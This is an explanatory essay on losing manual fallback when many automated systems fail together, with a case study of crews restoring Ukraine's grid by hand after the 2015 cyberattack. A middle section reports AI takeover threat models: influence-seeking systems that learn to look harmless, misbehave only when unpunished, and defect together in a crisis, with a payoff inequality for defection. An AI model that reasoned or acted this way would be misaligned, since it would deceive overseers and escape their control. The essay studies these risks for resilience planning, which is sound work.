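# Loss of manual fallback and recovery from simultaneous automation failure

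## What manual fallback is and how it is lost

Manual fallback is the ability of people to keep a function going when the automation that normally performs it is unavailable. A hospital has it if nurses can chart on paper, and a waterworks has it if staff can open the valves by hand. Most planning for it covers a short outage at one organisation. The larger question is whether people could restart the economy before food and fuel ran out if a great many automated systems, including artificial intelligence (AI), failed or stopped cooperating at the same time.

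Card payments show on a small scale how a fallback disappears. Hyman (2026), in *Swiping left on magnetic stripes*, a history published by Mastercard, recalls that shop clerks once wrote down each customer's account details by hand and later pressed the card against carbon-paper forms in a flatbed imprinter. Neither method needed electricity. Electronic terminals then replaced the imprinter, which became a backup for power cuts. It is now a poor backup because, according to SuperMoney's *The Knuckle-Buster Chronicles*, a consumer-finance explainer, the forms have become scarce and expensive, employees often lack the training to use the machine, and it works badly with cards that have no raised digits.

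Sweden has recently restored part of such a fallback. Offline payment was previously limited, and contactless cards and mobile wallets did not work offline at all, according to Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak*. Card issuers, card networks, retailers and the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, reached an agreement in October 2025 and then had to make the technical and regulatory changes mentioned in the Riksbank's *Offline card payments*. Since 1 July 2026, most adult cardholders have been able to buy food, medicine and fuel during a data outage of up to seven days if they have the physical card and remember the PIN, the Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains. The terminals still need power. Restoring this one function took about nine months from agreement to launch, in a rich country where everything else was running normally.

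### The five parts of a fallback

A working fallback has five parts: procedures, people, controls, information and spares. Procedures set out who does what once the machine stops, and on whose authority. For example, the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* asks card networks to set a "floor limit" of at least 2,000 kronor, up to which a shop can take an offline payment at the card issuer's risk. Without that rule, a shop with working equipment would have reason to turn customers away. The people are enough staff who know the procedure to carry it out. Controls are the physical means of acting on a process, such as the handwheel on a valve or the raised digits on a card. Information is what staff must know to act sensibly, such as which customers can be relied on to pay or which patients are allergic to penicillin. Spares are the things that manual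 work uses up, such as paper forms and fuses.

Routine cost-cutting removes all five. A company that installs new software rewrites its manuals around the new screens and stops updating the old procedures, because it would have to pay someone to do so. The clerks who remember the old way retire, and their managers don't replace them because the work now takes fewer people. When a valve wears out, the purchasing department buys a cheaper model that only a motor can turn. Records move from a filing cabinet to a server, which is better in nearly every respect but leaves them inaccessible when the server is down.

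The reasoning for cutting spares is documented. In *Identifying Risks and Mitigating Disruptions in the Automotive Supply Chain*, Simchi-Levi, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) modelled Ford's suppliers to find out where a stoppage would hurt the company most. The model also identifies suppliers with unusually large stocks, which they describe as potential waste that a firm can cut to save money. This is sensible advice for a car maker that faces one disruption at a time. But as each firm follows it, the whole economy loses stock it would need if many suppliers stopped together.

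None of the five parts can substitute for another. A shop with an imprinter and a trained clerk but no forms cannot take a card payment, and once the forms are gone, training the next clerk wastes money. Losing one part therefore gives the shop a good reason to drop the others. The gap stays hidden in daily operation for as long as the automated system works. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) urges infrastructure operators to keep the ability to revert to older or manual modes. He concedes that these modes are less efficient to run and that maintaining them alongside the automation is a real expense.

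### Bainbridge's ironies

Operators' skills are the part of a manual fallback that decays even when nobody cuts the budget. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why. Lisanne Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process plants, where operators control continuous flows of material. Her argument begins with a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, and must also watch the automatic system and take over or call for help when it goes wrong.

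Taking over a process manually requires skill. An experienced operator moves the process to a new level with few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching a screen may be a novice again. A takeover usually happens because something has broken, so the operator must take unusual actions under time pressure while judging whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Bainbridge concludes that the person who takes over should be more skilled and less heavily loaded than average. Automation tends to reduce the operator's skill and increase the workload at takeover.

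Operators also lose their knowledge of the process without practice. This knowledge develops through use and through seeing the results of one's actions, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without practice would stick. Operators also need a current picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator summoned by an alarm doesn't have that time. He also may not have been watching closely, because people can't monitor a display effectively for more than about 30 minutes when almost nothing on it changes. An automatic controller can make this worse by compensating for a developing fault, which hides the trend until it is out of control.

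Bainbridge's remark about generations matters most for a whole economy. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, and one who was 25 then is 68 now. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants were "riding on" the operators' manual skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Her modest remedies were to let operators run the process by hand for a short time in every shift or to give them simulators. Operators seem to have wanted something like the first. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to keep the shift from switching the process to manual. Simulators are limited because nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. The paper's last irony about training is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, and that spending is hard to justify.

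*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper that argues from earlier studies and plant experience, without an experiment of its own. Researchers have since measured skill loss directly. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) revisited the argument in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, using case studies from three fields to see where the ironies persisted. A more recent blog post, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies the argument to office work, where AI agents do the job and a person is supposed to step in if they fail.

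### Tight coupling

Whether Bainbridge's operator has time to act depends on what the sociologist Charles Perrow called coupling, an idea he developed after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. According to the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, people in a loosely coupled system can wait, change the order of the steps or try another method. The article's example is a university, where somebody can find a replacement for an absent teacher. In a tightly coupled system, the steps follow a fixed order without pause, only one method works, and there is little slack in supplies or staff. A dam is tightly coupled because nobody can isolate a failing part from the rest.

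Loosely coupled systems often have buffers and substitutes by luck, but tightly coupled systems have only those that a designer put there. This matters for manual fallback because people who say that society would muddle through usually have improvisation in mind, and improvisation is characteristic of loosely coupled systems. Tight coupling also makes it hard to decide who should be in command. Fast processes call for decisions at the centre, where someone can see the whole system, but only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of small faults.

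In a passage that Jackson quotes, Perrow wrote that in such systems recovery from the initial disturbance is impossible and that the disturbance will spread "quickly and irretrievably for at least some time". He was describing an accident that spreads faster than operators can control it, and he did not claim that the damage lasts forever. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, which proposes a different systems approach to safety, still calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic about what people can do. The encyclopedia article reports that most risky systems have loosened or simplified over time, as air traffic control did by using separation rules and narrow routes. Tight coupling is therefore a choice, and people can reverse it if they are willing to give up its economic advantages.

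### One failure and many at once

When a single system fails, outsiders help repair it. A neighbouring utility sends crews, for example, or a manufacturer ships a part overnight. In a simultaneous failure, many automated systems stop or misbehave at once, either by accident or through their own coordinated action. Some of the usual helpers are then unavailable, and many more people need them. Simchi-Levi and colleagues noticed a mild form of this in their work on Ford. A supplier that stops delivering to one firm has probably stopped delivering to others too, and all of them then turn to the same backup suppliers.

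The CrowdStrike incident of 2024 falls somewhere in between. The cybersecurity firm distributed a faulty update that simultaneously crashed Windows computers and left them unable to restart. Jackson cites cost estimates of more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Technicians had to repair the affected machines by hand, and this worked. But they had electricity, telephones and plenty of computers that did not run the software, and the update did not actively resist their repairs.

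### Endurance time and restart time

Whether a stoppage is an expensive nuisance or a disaster depends on endurance time and restart time. Endurance time is how long a function can continue on stored fuel, batteries, food or parts once its supply stops. Restart time is how long it takes to restore that supply. Recovery requires restart time to be shorter than endurance time, so that supply returns before stocks run out.

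Simchi-Levi and colleagues use close equivalents, "time-to-survive" and "time-to-recover". Many of Ford's suppliers had a time-to-survive of less than a week. For 2,773 of the 4,534 sites examined, a stoppage would not have reduced Ford's production, while 408 sites were in the group with the highest losses. Some of the largest losses would have come from suppliers of parts on which Ford spent relatively little, so a planner who protects only the obviously important sites will miss them. Simchi-Levi and colleagues also warn that suppliers may be optimistic about how fast they can recover, which is a reason to distrust any untested restart time.

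This arithmetic has worked outside the car industry. In February 2020 Simchi-Levi and a colleague used it to predict that the pandemic would force thousands of companies in the United States and Europe to slow or close plants by mid-March. Purdue University's *Predicting the Path to Supply-Chain Recovery* (2026), a notice from Simchi-Levi's current employer, says that press reports confirmed the forecast. Those factories could reopen after running out of stock because a car plant can sit idle for a month, but a city's water supply cannot stop for that long.

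Two complications pull in opposite directions. Restart times add up when one function needs another first. If a waterworks takes two days to restart and cannot begin until power returns on the fourth day, the city needs six days of stored water. On the other side, even a poor fallback stretches endurance. If a stock S drains at a rate of consumption c while manual work replaces it at a rate m, it lasts

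E = S / (c − m)

for as long as c is larger than m. Ten days' worth of food lasts ten days if production stops altogether. If people working by hand can manage 60 percent of normal output, it lasts twenty-five. If they can also get by on 60 percent of normal consumption, the stock stops shrinking. A fallback need not be anywhere near as good as the automation to make the difference between recovery and famine.

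### Automation, AI and industry

Conventional automation follows fixed rules written by engineers. For example, a programmable logic controller, the small industrial computer that runs pumps and conveyor belts, might close a valve when a tank is full. Engineers can read those rules, test them and reload them from a copy. Current AI systems learn their behaviour from data, and nobody can read it as a list of rules. They can take over work that used to need judgement, including planning repairs, and many of them run in distant data centres, so they depend on someone else's electricity and network. They might also fail differently. Jackson's list of risks includes scenarios in which AI systems intentionally disrupt infrastructure to gain more power for themselves. A conventional controller would not do this on its own, though a human attacker can misuse one.

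Losing AI differs from losing conventional automation. Where AI only advises a plant's staff, or fine-tunes controllers that still run on fixed logic, the staff can switch the AI off and carry on less efficiently. Jackson worries about the next stage, in which operators have redesigned a system so that it cannot function at all without AI. Much of the historical evidence on recovery concerns conventional automation, so it is good evidence about whether people can still operate equipment by hand, but weaker evidence about whether they could replace the judgement that AI had come to supply.

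Loss of automation also differs from loss of industry. Loss of automation leaves the machines, fuel and materials in place but removes the systems that ran them. A tractor whose guidance computer has died can still plough if it has a steering wheel and somebody who can drive it, so extra workers can make up for much of the loss, provided the five parts of the fallback exist. Loss of industry removes supplies such as diesel and fertiliser. The tractor cannot run without diesel, and no number of extra workers can replace a fertiliser plant at anything like its output. A loss of automation becomes a loss of industry if it lasts until the fuel tanks are empty and people cannot run the refinery by hand.

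The word "unrecoverable" appears often in arguments about such failures, including AI researcher Paul Christiano's argument about what he calls "correlated automation failure", and it can mean two things. It can mean that people cannot restore essential supplies before stocks run out, and die in large numbers. It can also mean that humans never regain control of the systems once these are running again. Either can happen without the other. An economy might return to full output within a month, with everyone fed, but be run by AI systems that nobody can ever remove. Or people might keep control throughout but starve because they cannot restart the pumps.

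## The argument that a simultaneous failure could not be undone

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) described an unrecoverable loss of machines long before anyone built an electronic computer. In the novel, a country destroyed most of its machinery after a scholar argued that machines were evolving and would come to rule people. The scholar's treatise describes what would happen if people lost every machine at one moment, down to knives and clothing, along with all machine-made food and all knowledge of mechanics: "we should become extinct in six weeks". A few might linger, but within a year or two they would become "worse than monkeys". The loss of knowledge is a severe condition because it stops people from making new tools, and modern writers who expect recovery usually assume that people would keep this knowledge.

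In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live in single underground rooms, and one worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. A Mending Apparatus repairs the Machine. When the recorded music develops gasps and the bathwater begins to smell, people complain to a committee and then get used to the faults. Eventually the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Nobody alive understands the Machine as a whole, so nobody can repair it, and the people underground die when it stops. Some exiles who have been living on the surface without the Machine survive.

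### Christiano's argument

The argument about AI comes from *What Failure Looks Like*, a 2019 essay by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what people want. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, refers readers to it for a more detailed account of this kind of scenario. The relevant half of the essay concerns "influence-seeking" systems, which act to gain and keep power, much as a corrupt official does. It runs roughly as follows:

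1. Training sometimes produces influence-seekers. Developers search through huge numbers of possible ways of behaving and keep whatever scores well. A system that wants influence also scores well, because a good score is how it gets deployed.
2. Small failures get fixed. An automated company might run off with the money, or a law-enforcement system might seize resources to avoid decommissioning. People correct such cases and give more responsibility to systems that seem harmless, which teaches influence-seekers to seem harmless. If people are good at this, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would alarm them.
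3. Automation spreads through the economy, and also through the work of catching bad systems, because human inspectors can't keep up.
4. A point comes after which people could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many systems fail together.
5. That point changes what influence-seekers gain by defecting. Before it, people would restore order and remove whatever had misbehaved. After it, a system may do better by holding power in the wreckage than by continuing to serve.

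Christiano expected the catastrophe to start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when society is least able to recover. Some systems would fail under the unfamiliar conditions, and their failures would make conditions even less familiar for the rest. Frightened people would add to the failures. He also thought the catastrophe could happen quietly, with military leaders giving an order that has no effect.

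Some systems in the cascade could therefore break and leave plants idle, while others could defect and keep plants running for their own purposes.

Christiano seems to have been thinking mainly of control. He wrote that his scenario differs from an ordinary disaster because people would afterwards face powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of. The fourth step also reads naturally as a claim about supply, but the essay offers little support for that claim. Christiano says only that it is hard to see how unaided humans could withstand such a failure without a large and possibly very expensive effort to depend less on brittle machines. This is an argument for manual fallback, but he does not estimate how long people would take to restart anything.

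### Why many systems might defect together

In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a later talk to other researchers, Christiano (2023) explained why he expected failures to coincide. He described a world in which AI systems run factories and data centres, write most computer code and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. A single system that misbehaves achieves little, because the others oppose it or alert people. Each system therefore behaves well as long as it expects the others to, but joining a takeover becomes the better choice if it expects them to join. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup, where people stay quiet until they think enough others will act.

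A simple inequality shows how the choice can flip. Suppose that continued cooperation is worth C to a system, that a successful takeover is worth G, that a failed attempt costs it L, and that it gives the attempt a probability p of success. Defecting pays when

pG − (1 − p)L > C, or equivalently p > (C + L) / (G + L).

With C = 10, G = 20 and L = 10, the system would need to be more than two-thirds sure of success before defecting. If G rises to 50 because people could no longer take power back afterwards, it would need to be only more than one-third sure. A war raises p, the chance of success, by making it harder for people to notice and correct strange behaviour. Seeing other systems defect also raises p, so a few early defections could set off many more.

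Fixing small failures might not do much to prevent a simultaneous one. Developers who penalise a system for wrecking a server hope that it will learn to behave, but it may instead learn to misbehave only when nobody can punish it. Christiano said it was unclear which of these a system would learn from training. He described his conclusions as speculative, with probabilities in the tens of percent.

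A listener objected that society was already this vulnerable, since a large fraction of humanity would die if the power grid failed. Christiano found this plausible and unremarkable. He thought people would probably be all right if every system trained with deep learning, the technique behind current AI, failed at once and tried to disempower them. So in February 2023 he did not believe that society had reached his fourth step with AI, although it might have reached it with electricity long before.

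Karnofsky estimates how many copies of an advanced AI could run at once. He supposes that training the first AI able to do any job a person could do remotely takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, a number he puts at 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. These figures assume that such AI arrives around 2036 and come from a rough forecasting model, so only their order of magnitude means much.

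The numbers are part of Karnofsky's reply to people who expect rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, to keep one another in check. His Cold Takes post argues that if AIs coordinate against humans, the total strength of each side is what matters. He also rejects the idea that people could simply turn the machines off. These arguments are about who would win a conflict, and they take the AIs' hostility and coordination as given. They support the claim that humans might never regain control, but he doesn't address whether people could restart an economy or restore supplies. He does call civilization "pretty robust", since it came through two world wars without seeming to approach collapse.

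### Objections to the argument

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, made the main objection in the discussion after Christiano's essay. He argued that the systems with the most influence also have the most to lose in a catastrophe, so they would police one another and strengthen safeguards against it. In the inequality above, C is large for a system that is already doing well. Ngo compared the situation to national leaders all staging coups at once. The world might already be unable to recover from that, but it is unlikely unless the leaders could coordinate and make promises that would still bind them afterwards.

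Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied that something like this had happened without much coordination during China's warlord era (usually dated 1916 to 1928), when many military commanders came to rule their own territories. Dai thought most leaders today don't attempt coups because they can't see how one would get them more of what they want than the power they already hold. He said AI systems might reason differently if they expected people to eventually take back the influence they had lost. Ngo answered that the key issue was whether enough systems could coordinate despite opposition from the rest. He thought this would be difficult for systems about as powerful as companies and fairly easy for systems about as powerful as countries.

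The Chinese example is good evidence that many armed subordinates can defect without a common plan, but poor evidence that the result would be irreversible. The Nationalists had nominally reunified the country by the end of 1928. Most Chinese people were peasants who grew food by hand whoever claimed to govern them, so nobody had to restart the farms after central authority broke down.

Another reader, who returned to the essay later, complained that it never explains what separates a recoverable shock from an unrecoverable one. The reader asked whether AI systems would need to control armies or whether controlling basic infrastructure would be enough, and how well the systems would have to cooperate to stop people from disabling them one at a time. These omissions made the reader less confident in the scenario.

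For supplies, the missing line is the point where restart time exceeds endurance time for some essential function. Engineers can estimate both times, but there is no similar measure for control. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, argued that the end state is AI control of the means of coercion, including robot armies, and that Christiano's wording hid this from readers. Christiano agreed that armies were a central example of what he meant by influence, but he expected people to lose control before AI systems could defeat a united humanity, because there would be easier ways to fail than losing an outright war.

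### The case for recovery

Most of the writing that expects recovery is about pandemics and nuclear war, so it bears on automation only indirectly. Luisa Rodriguez asks in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020) whether people would die out if their support systems failed. She defines collapse as the near-total failure of the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government for more than six months. The closest of her three cases to an automation failure is the mildest, in which a disaster such as a pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves roads, buildings and power lines intact.

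Rodriguez doubts that civilization would collapse everywhere in this case. If it did, the survivors would live at first on what remained in shops, warehouses and fuel tanks. She calls this time the grace period, a term from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. People without the necessary skills would use it to learn to farm, hunt or fish.

She considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case and supports her view with some arithmetic. If survivors live in n separate groups, and each group independently has a probability q of dying out, the chance that everyone dies is qⁿ. When each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out, this is about 1 in 3,000 for 800 groups and 45 percent for 80 groups.

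But a failure can count as unrecoverable without causing extinction. Food stocks would feed a population in the billions for several months to a year, and Rodriguez expects violent competition for them. If the mild case did lead to collapse, she thinks only 10 to 100 million of the 4 billion people who survived the initial disaster would remain alive, which means at least 97.5 percent of them would die. Humanity would survive, but it would have failed to restore essential supplies before stocks ran out, which is one sense of "unrecoverable."

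One commenter on Rodriguez's post thought this far too pessimistic. They argued that agriculture makes up only around 5 percent of the world economy, and much of that effort goes into luxuries such as meat, so a crisis would free a vast number of workers for essential jobs. Power stations and water treatment plants mostly work in parallel, so people could run the better half of them without the rest. Wartime economies have also changed what they produce very quickly. Another commenter doubted that workers would turn up during such a deadly pandemic, and had concluded that soldiers could not feasibly replace them. This concern applies much less to an automation failure, which leaves the workers alive and gives them no infection to fear. The spare labour argument is therefore stronger for an automation failure than for a pandemic, as long as the extra workers can operate the plants.

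In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill considers whether survivors of a collapse would rebuild an industrial civilization. He thinks they very probably would, even after a catastrophe that killed 99 percent of people. Much of their knowledge would survive in libraries, and they could take apart and copy the machines that remained. He also points to how quickly people have repaired ruined cities. In Hiroshima, a streetcar line was running again within three days of the atomic bombing. But he worries that people have been using up the easily mined coal that a second industrial revolution might need.

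Rodriguez (2022), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation*, concludes that survivors could industrialise again, but potentially much more slowly than the first time, because they would have less access to resources and would have to relearn crucial skills. This follow-up is now labelled "outdated research". A delay of generations would matter little to a writer asking about humanity's long-term future, but eventual recovery would not help people in a city with two weeks of food.

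An economy might also recover without its earlier institutions. *Odds of recovering values after collapse* (2022) separates the recovery of science, technology and the economy from the recovery of political systems and values, such as democracy. MacAskill and the philosopher Nick Beckstead have suggested that values would probably be worse after a collapse. OscarD (2026), in *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse*, thinks they are overconfident and that democracy would quite likely survive or return, but remains mostly uncertain. This debate is closer to the question of control, but it is about what sort of society people would choose or drift into, whereas Christiano is concerned that people would no longer be the ones deciding.

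### The five recovery assumptions

Arguments for recovery depend on five assumptions: people know how to do the work, equipment is intact, stocks last long enough, help comes from outside, and the cause stops. Butler's scholar imagined a case in which the first three do not hold.

Rodriguez takes seriously the problem that people might not know how to survive. She retells the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's accounts of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well, including the more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition, who died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did. She answers that between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and that others could learn from them or from books. She searched the *SAS Survival Handbook*, a popular wilderness guide, for the skills that Henrich's explorers had lacked and found almost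 all of them. She concedes that these skills would still be hard to learn. They are also skills for living without industry, so mastering them would not enable anyone to start a refinery.

Rodriguez's mildest case and the proposal to run only the better half of the power stations both depend on intact equipment. An automation failure may not meet this condition, even though the pumps and turbines are still there. If a pump accepts commands only from a controller that has failed, it is as useless as a broken pump until somebody finds a way around the controller. Stopping the controls without warning may also damage some equipment.

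The length of the grace period is very uncertain. Rodriguez describes her estimates as rough, with poor sources and dubious assumptions. She assumes, for example, that people would eat the food before it spoiled, which is doubtful if refrigerators have no power. She also leaves out farm animals, which could make her estimates too low. The more optimistic commenter counted about a billion cattle, a billion sheep and 700 million pigs that people could eat. More importantly for automation, half the population has already died in her mild case, so the survivors have twice as much food each, whereas an automation failure would begin with everyone still alive and needing food.

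Most disasters strike unevenly, so places that escape the worst damage can help the others recover. Rodriguez finds it extremely difficult to construct a catastrophe that would affect the whole world equally, and expects people in badly hit regions to have a better chance if they can reach less affected ones. Hiroshima's repair crews could use electricity and materials from outside the bombed area. Software is an exception because organisations on every continent may run the same program and lose it in the same hour.

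Rodriguez acknowledges that a shared cause would make her extinction calculation too optimistic. If there is a probability r that one cause destroys every group, the chance of extinction becomes

r + (1 − r)qⁿ,

which cannot fall below r however many groups there are. For extinction through automation failure alone, r is probably tiny, since subsistence farmers, like Forster's exiles, depend on very little automation. Industrial countries are in a worse position, because a failure that hits all of them together leaves none to help the others.

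The disasters in this literature also end on their own. A pandemic can run out of people to infect, and Rodriguez expects the cooling after a nuclear war to last ten years at most. She deliberately leaves aside the possibility that a second catastrophe follows the first. Even OscarD, who imagines a country starting a nuclear war because it is losing the race to build superintelligent AI, writes about recovering from the war and the nuclear winter. An accidental software failure fits this pattern reasonably well, because technicians can remove the fault without opposition. Influence-seeking systems, however, could keep interfering with repairs as long as they had power and equipment. Skilled workers, working machines, full warehouses and willing neighbours would then give people time to regain control, but would not be enough to restore it.

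## Restoring power by hand in Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. They broke into the computers of three regional distributors, which carry power from the high-voltage grid to homes and businesses, and switched off dozens of substations. To stop repairs, they then wrecked equipment that the operators needed to switch the substations back on remotely. Crews restored the supply by hand within six hours. According to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American power industry's information-sharing centre, this was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause a power cut.

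Much of the evidence comes from an American team that interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organisations. According to the US government's public alert, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the team could not examine the technical evidence independently, but documents and other reports supported the staff's account. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers.

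### What the operators lost

Each distributor ran its substations through a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which shows dispatchers the state of the network and lets them operate circuit breakers remotely. A breaker is a large switch that cuts off power to everything beyond it when opened. The attackers had been inside the companies' networks for at least six months and had stolen the remote login passwords.

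Whitehead, Owens and colleagues (2017) reconstructed the attack in *Ukraine Cyber-Induced Power Outage*. The attackers opened the first breaker at 3:30 pm, moved on to a second company a minute later and reached the third at about 4 pm. Operators watched the cursors move across their screens but could not stop them. At 4:10 pm, staff at one company disabled the administrator account the attackers were using, but they switched to another. Staff then shut down the whole SCADA system, and finally the remote connection. One company blocked remote access in time to save a single substation. The attack lasted about an hour and cut off more than 130 megawatts of demand.

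Counts of the substations differ. SANS and E-ISAC gave at least 27 and suspected there were more. There must have been, since Kyivoblenergo, which serves the area around Kyiv, alone reported 30. ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, put the total at more than 50 in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an update to a separate alert with restricted circulation.

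Dispatchers with working screens could have closed the breakers again in minutes, so the attackers disabled the systems needed to restore power. They ran KillDisk, a program that left computers unable to start. They corrupted the firmware of the converters that passed SCADA commands to the substations, and neither field staff nor the manufacturer could repair these devices. They also changed passwords and scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to switch off.

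The loss of SCADA alone would not have caused a blackout. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* draws on first-hand experience of many control system failures in which no customer lost power, because breakers stay as they are until something moves them. Running without SCADA adds risk, but a distribution grid can tolerate losing its controls far better than it can tolerate an attacker using them. In a simultaneous automation failure, it would also matter whether the controls had stopped working or were in an attacker's hands.

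### How crews restored the supply

The companies first took their SCADA systems offline and switched to manual operation, which Whitehead and colleagues conclude was the only way to restore power. This shut the attackers out but left dispatchers unable to see which parts of the network had no power.

Customers' calls normally help utilities learn about outages, but the attackers had flooded the call centres with automated calls. Kyivoblenergo said this slowed its response. SANS and E-ISAC thought the calls were more likely meant to frustrate customers than to hide the outages. At one company the attackers also disabled the internal telephone server, which cut headquarters off from regional offices and substations. ICS-CERT does not explain how dispatchers there reached their crews, but they may have used mobile phones or radios.

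Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers. A breaker under local control usually ignores remote commands, so switching to manual also protected it against another intrusion. Kyivoblenergo had reconnected all its customers by 6:56 pm, and the other companies finished within about six hours of the attack.

The speed of this kind of restoration depends mainly on the number of crews. If N substations each need h hours of driving and switching, and k crews share them evenly, the work takes about

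T = Nh / k.

If each of 50 substations took one crew an hour and a half, 13 crews would finish in just under six hours and five crews would need fifteen. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a company that has cut its field staff would still recover, though more slowly, as long as crews could operate its breakers on site.

More than two months after power was restored, staff were still operating substations manually and could not work the breakers remotely, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022). The companies had to replace the ruined converters. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the companies did not trust their networks enough to return to normal operation.

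Manual operation takes a lot of labour if it has to continue for months. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations around the clock would take 210 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays or illness. A company might need to staff only some of its substations, but it would still have to find these workers while its other staff rebuilt the computers.

### Why it worked

E&E News reported in a later article in the same series that the substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era. The companies had added remote control without removing them. SANS and E-ISAC thought the companies were attractive targets because they had automated enough for an intruder to open breakers at many substations remotely.

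The crews also knew the work. ICS-CERT found that the companies had no plan for a control system being used against them, but that their experience with manual operation let them recover quickly. Suzanne Spaulding, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security, credited the people who got into trucks and "knew where to go". Skilled people can therefore make up for a missing written procedure, at least on equipment they know well.

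The crews may have owed some of this skill to an unreliable grid. Sobczak and Behr note that many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for much of the decade after independence, and that people in the two more rural areas were used to power cuts. Bainbridge's argument about reliable automation would predict this, since crews who often have to restore power get more practice than crews on a more dependable network.

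The attackers had struck only the distribution level. The high-voltage grid stayed live, so closing a breaker reconnected customers to a working supply at once. Nobody had to restart power stations or rebuild a dead grid piece by piece, which is much harder.

The affected area was also small. SANS and E-ISAC rated the outage's effect on Ukraine's power system as low because it was short and reached a very small share of the country's consumers. Outside help was available if the companies needed it. There was also little concern about how long people could manage without power, because hospitals and important government buildings commonly had backup generators and daytime temperatures in much of the country were above 10°C, unusually mild for December.

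A year later, a second attack hit the transmission grid rather than local distribution. According to a conference presentation by Slowik (2018), a substation belonging to Ukrenergo, the national transmission operator, lost power shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016. Staff switched to manual mode and began restoring power within 30 minutes. UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024) reports that the outage affected one-fifth of Kyiv's residents and was the first blackout caused by malware designed to attack a grid autonomously. Slowik adds that the malware's makers also designed it to hinder recovery. Manual fallback therefore worked against autonomous malware as well as against attackers operating the controls themselves, though only one substation was involved.

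### Whether a more automated grid could do the same

SANS praised the Ukrainian crews but warned that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems by hand. ICS-CERT made a similar point about the United States, whose infrastructure it considered generally more automated. Both warnings were untested expert judgements, unsupported by a drill, a count of available crews or a comparison with another utility's recovery.

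There are good reasons to believe it. Remote control lets a utility employ fewer field workers, which lowers k in the equation above, and crews who rarely visit a substation will take longer there, which raises h. Marty Edwards, then director of ICS-CERT, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain with staff in one small region than across several states. But these arguments are mostly about speed. A utility that needs fifteen hours instead of six still restores power before most emergency stocks run out. It has a much more serious problem if it has bought breakers that nobody can operate on site, and none of the warnings includes an estimate of how common those are.

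Michael Assante, one of the analysts behind the SANS and E-ISAC study, had argued with two colleagues for putting people and non-programmable backup controls back into the most vital parts of the grid. One of the three remembered a worker called Fred, who used to sleep at his substation and would change a setting when told to. Tom Fanning, the head of the utility Southern Company, said that the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it". Past manual operation is weak evidence that the industry could do it now, because the people who did it had different equipment and far more practice.

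Cris Thomas, a strategist at a network security company, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and preferred better patches and more secure code. These would make an attack less likely to succeed, but would not help a utility whose controls had already failed. Assante noted that operators who have restored the power may not know whether malware is still hidden in their equipment, a problem in any recovery from hostile software. In Ukraine, this doubt helped keep the distributors in manual mode long after their customers had electricity again.

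### Repairing the grid during the war

Since October 2022 Russia has attacked Ukraine's energy system with missiles and drones. In 2015 the crews had intact breakers to close, and the attack ended within about an hour. Crews now have to repair destroyed equipment while the attacks continue. Their repairs therefore provide little evidence about operating equipment without automation, but a good deal about recovering when equipment is repeatedly destroyed.

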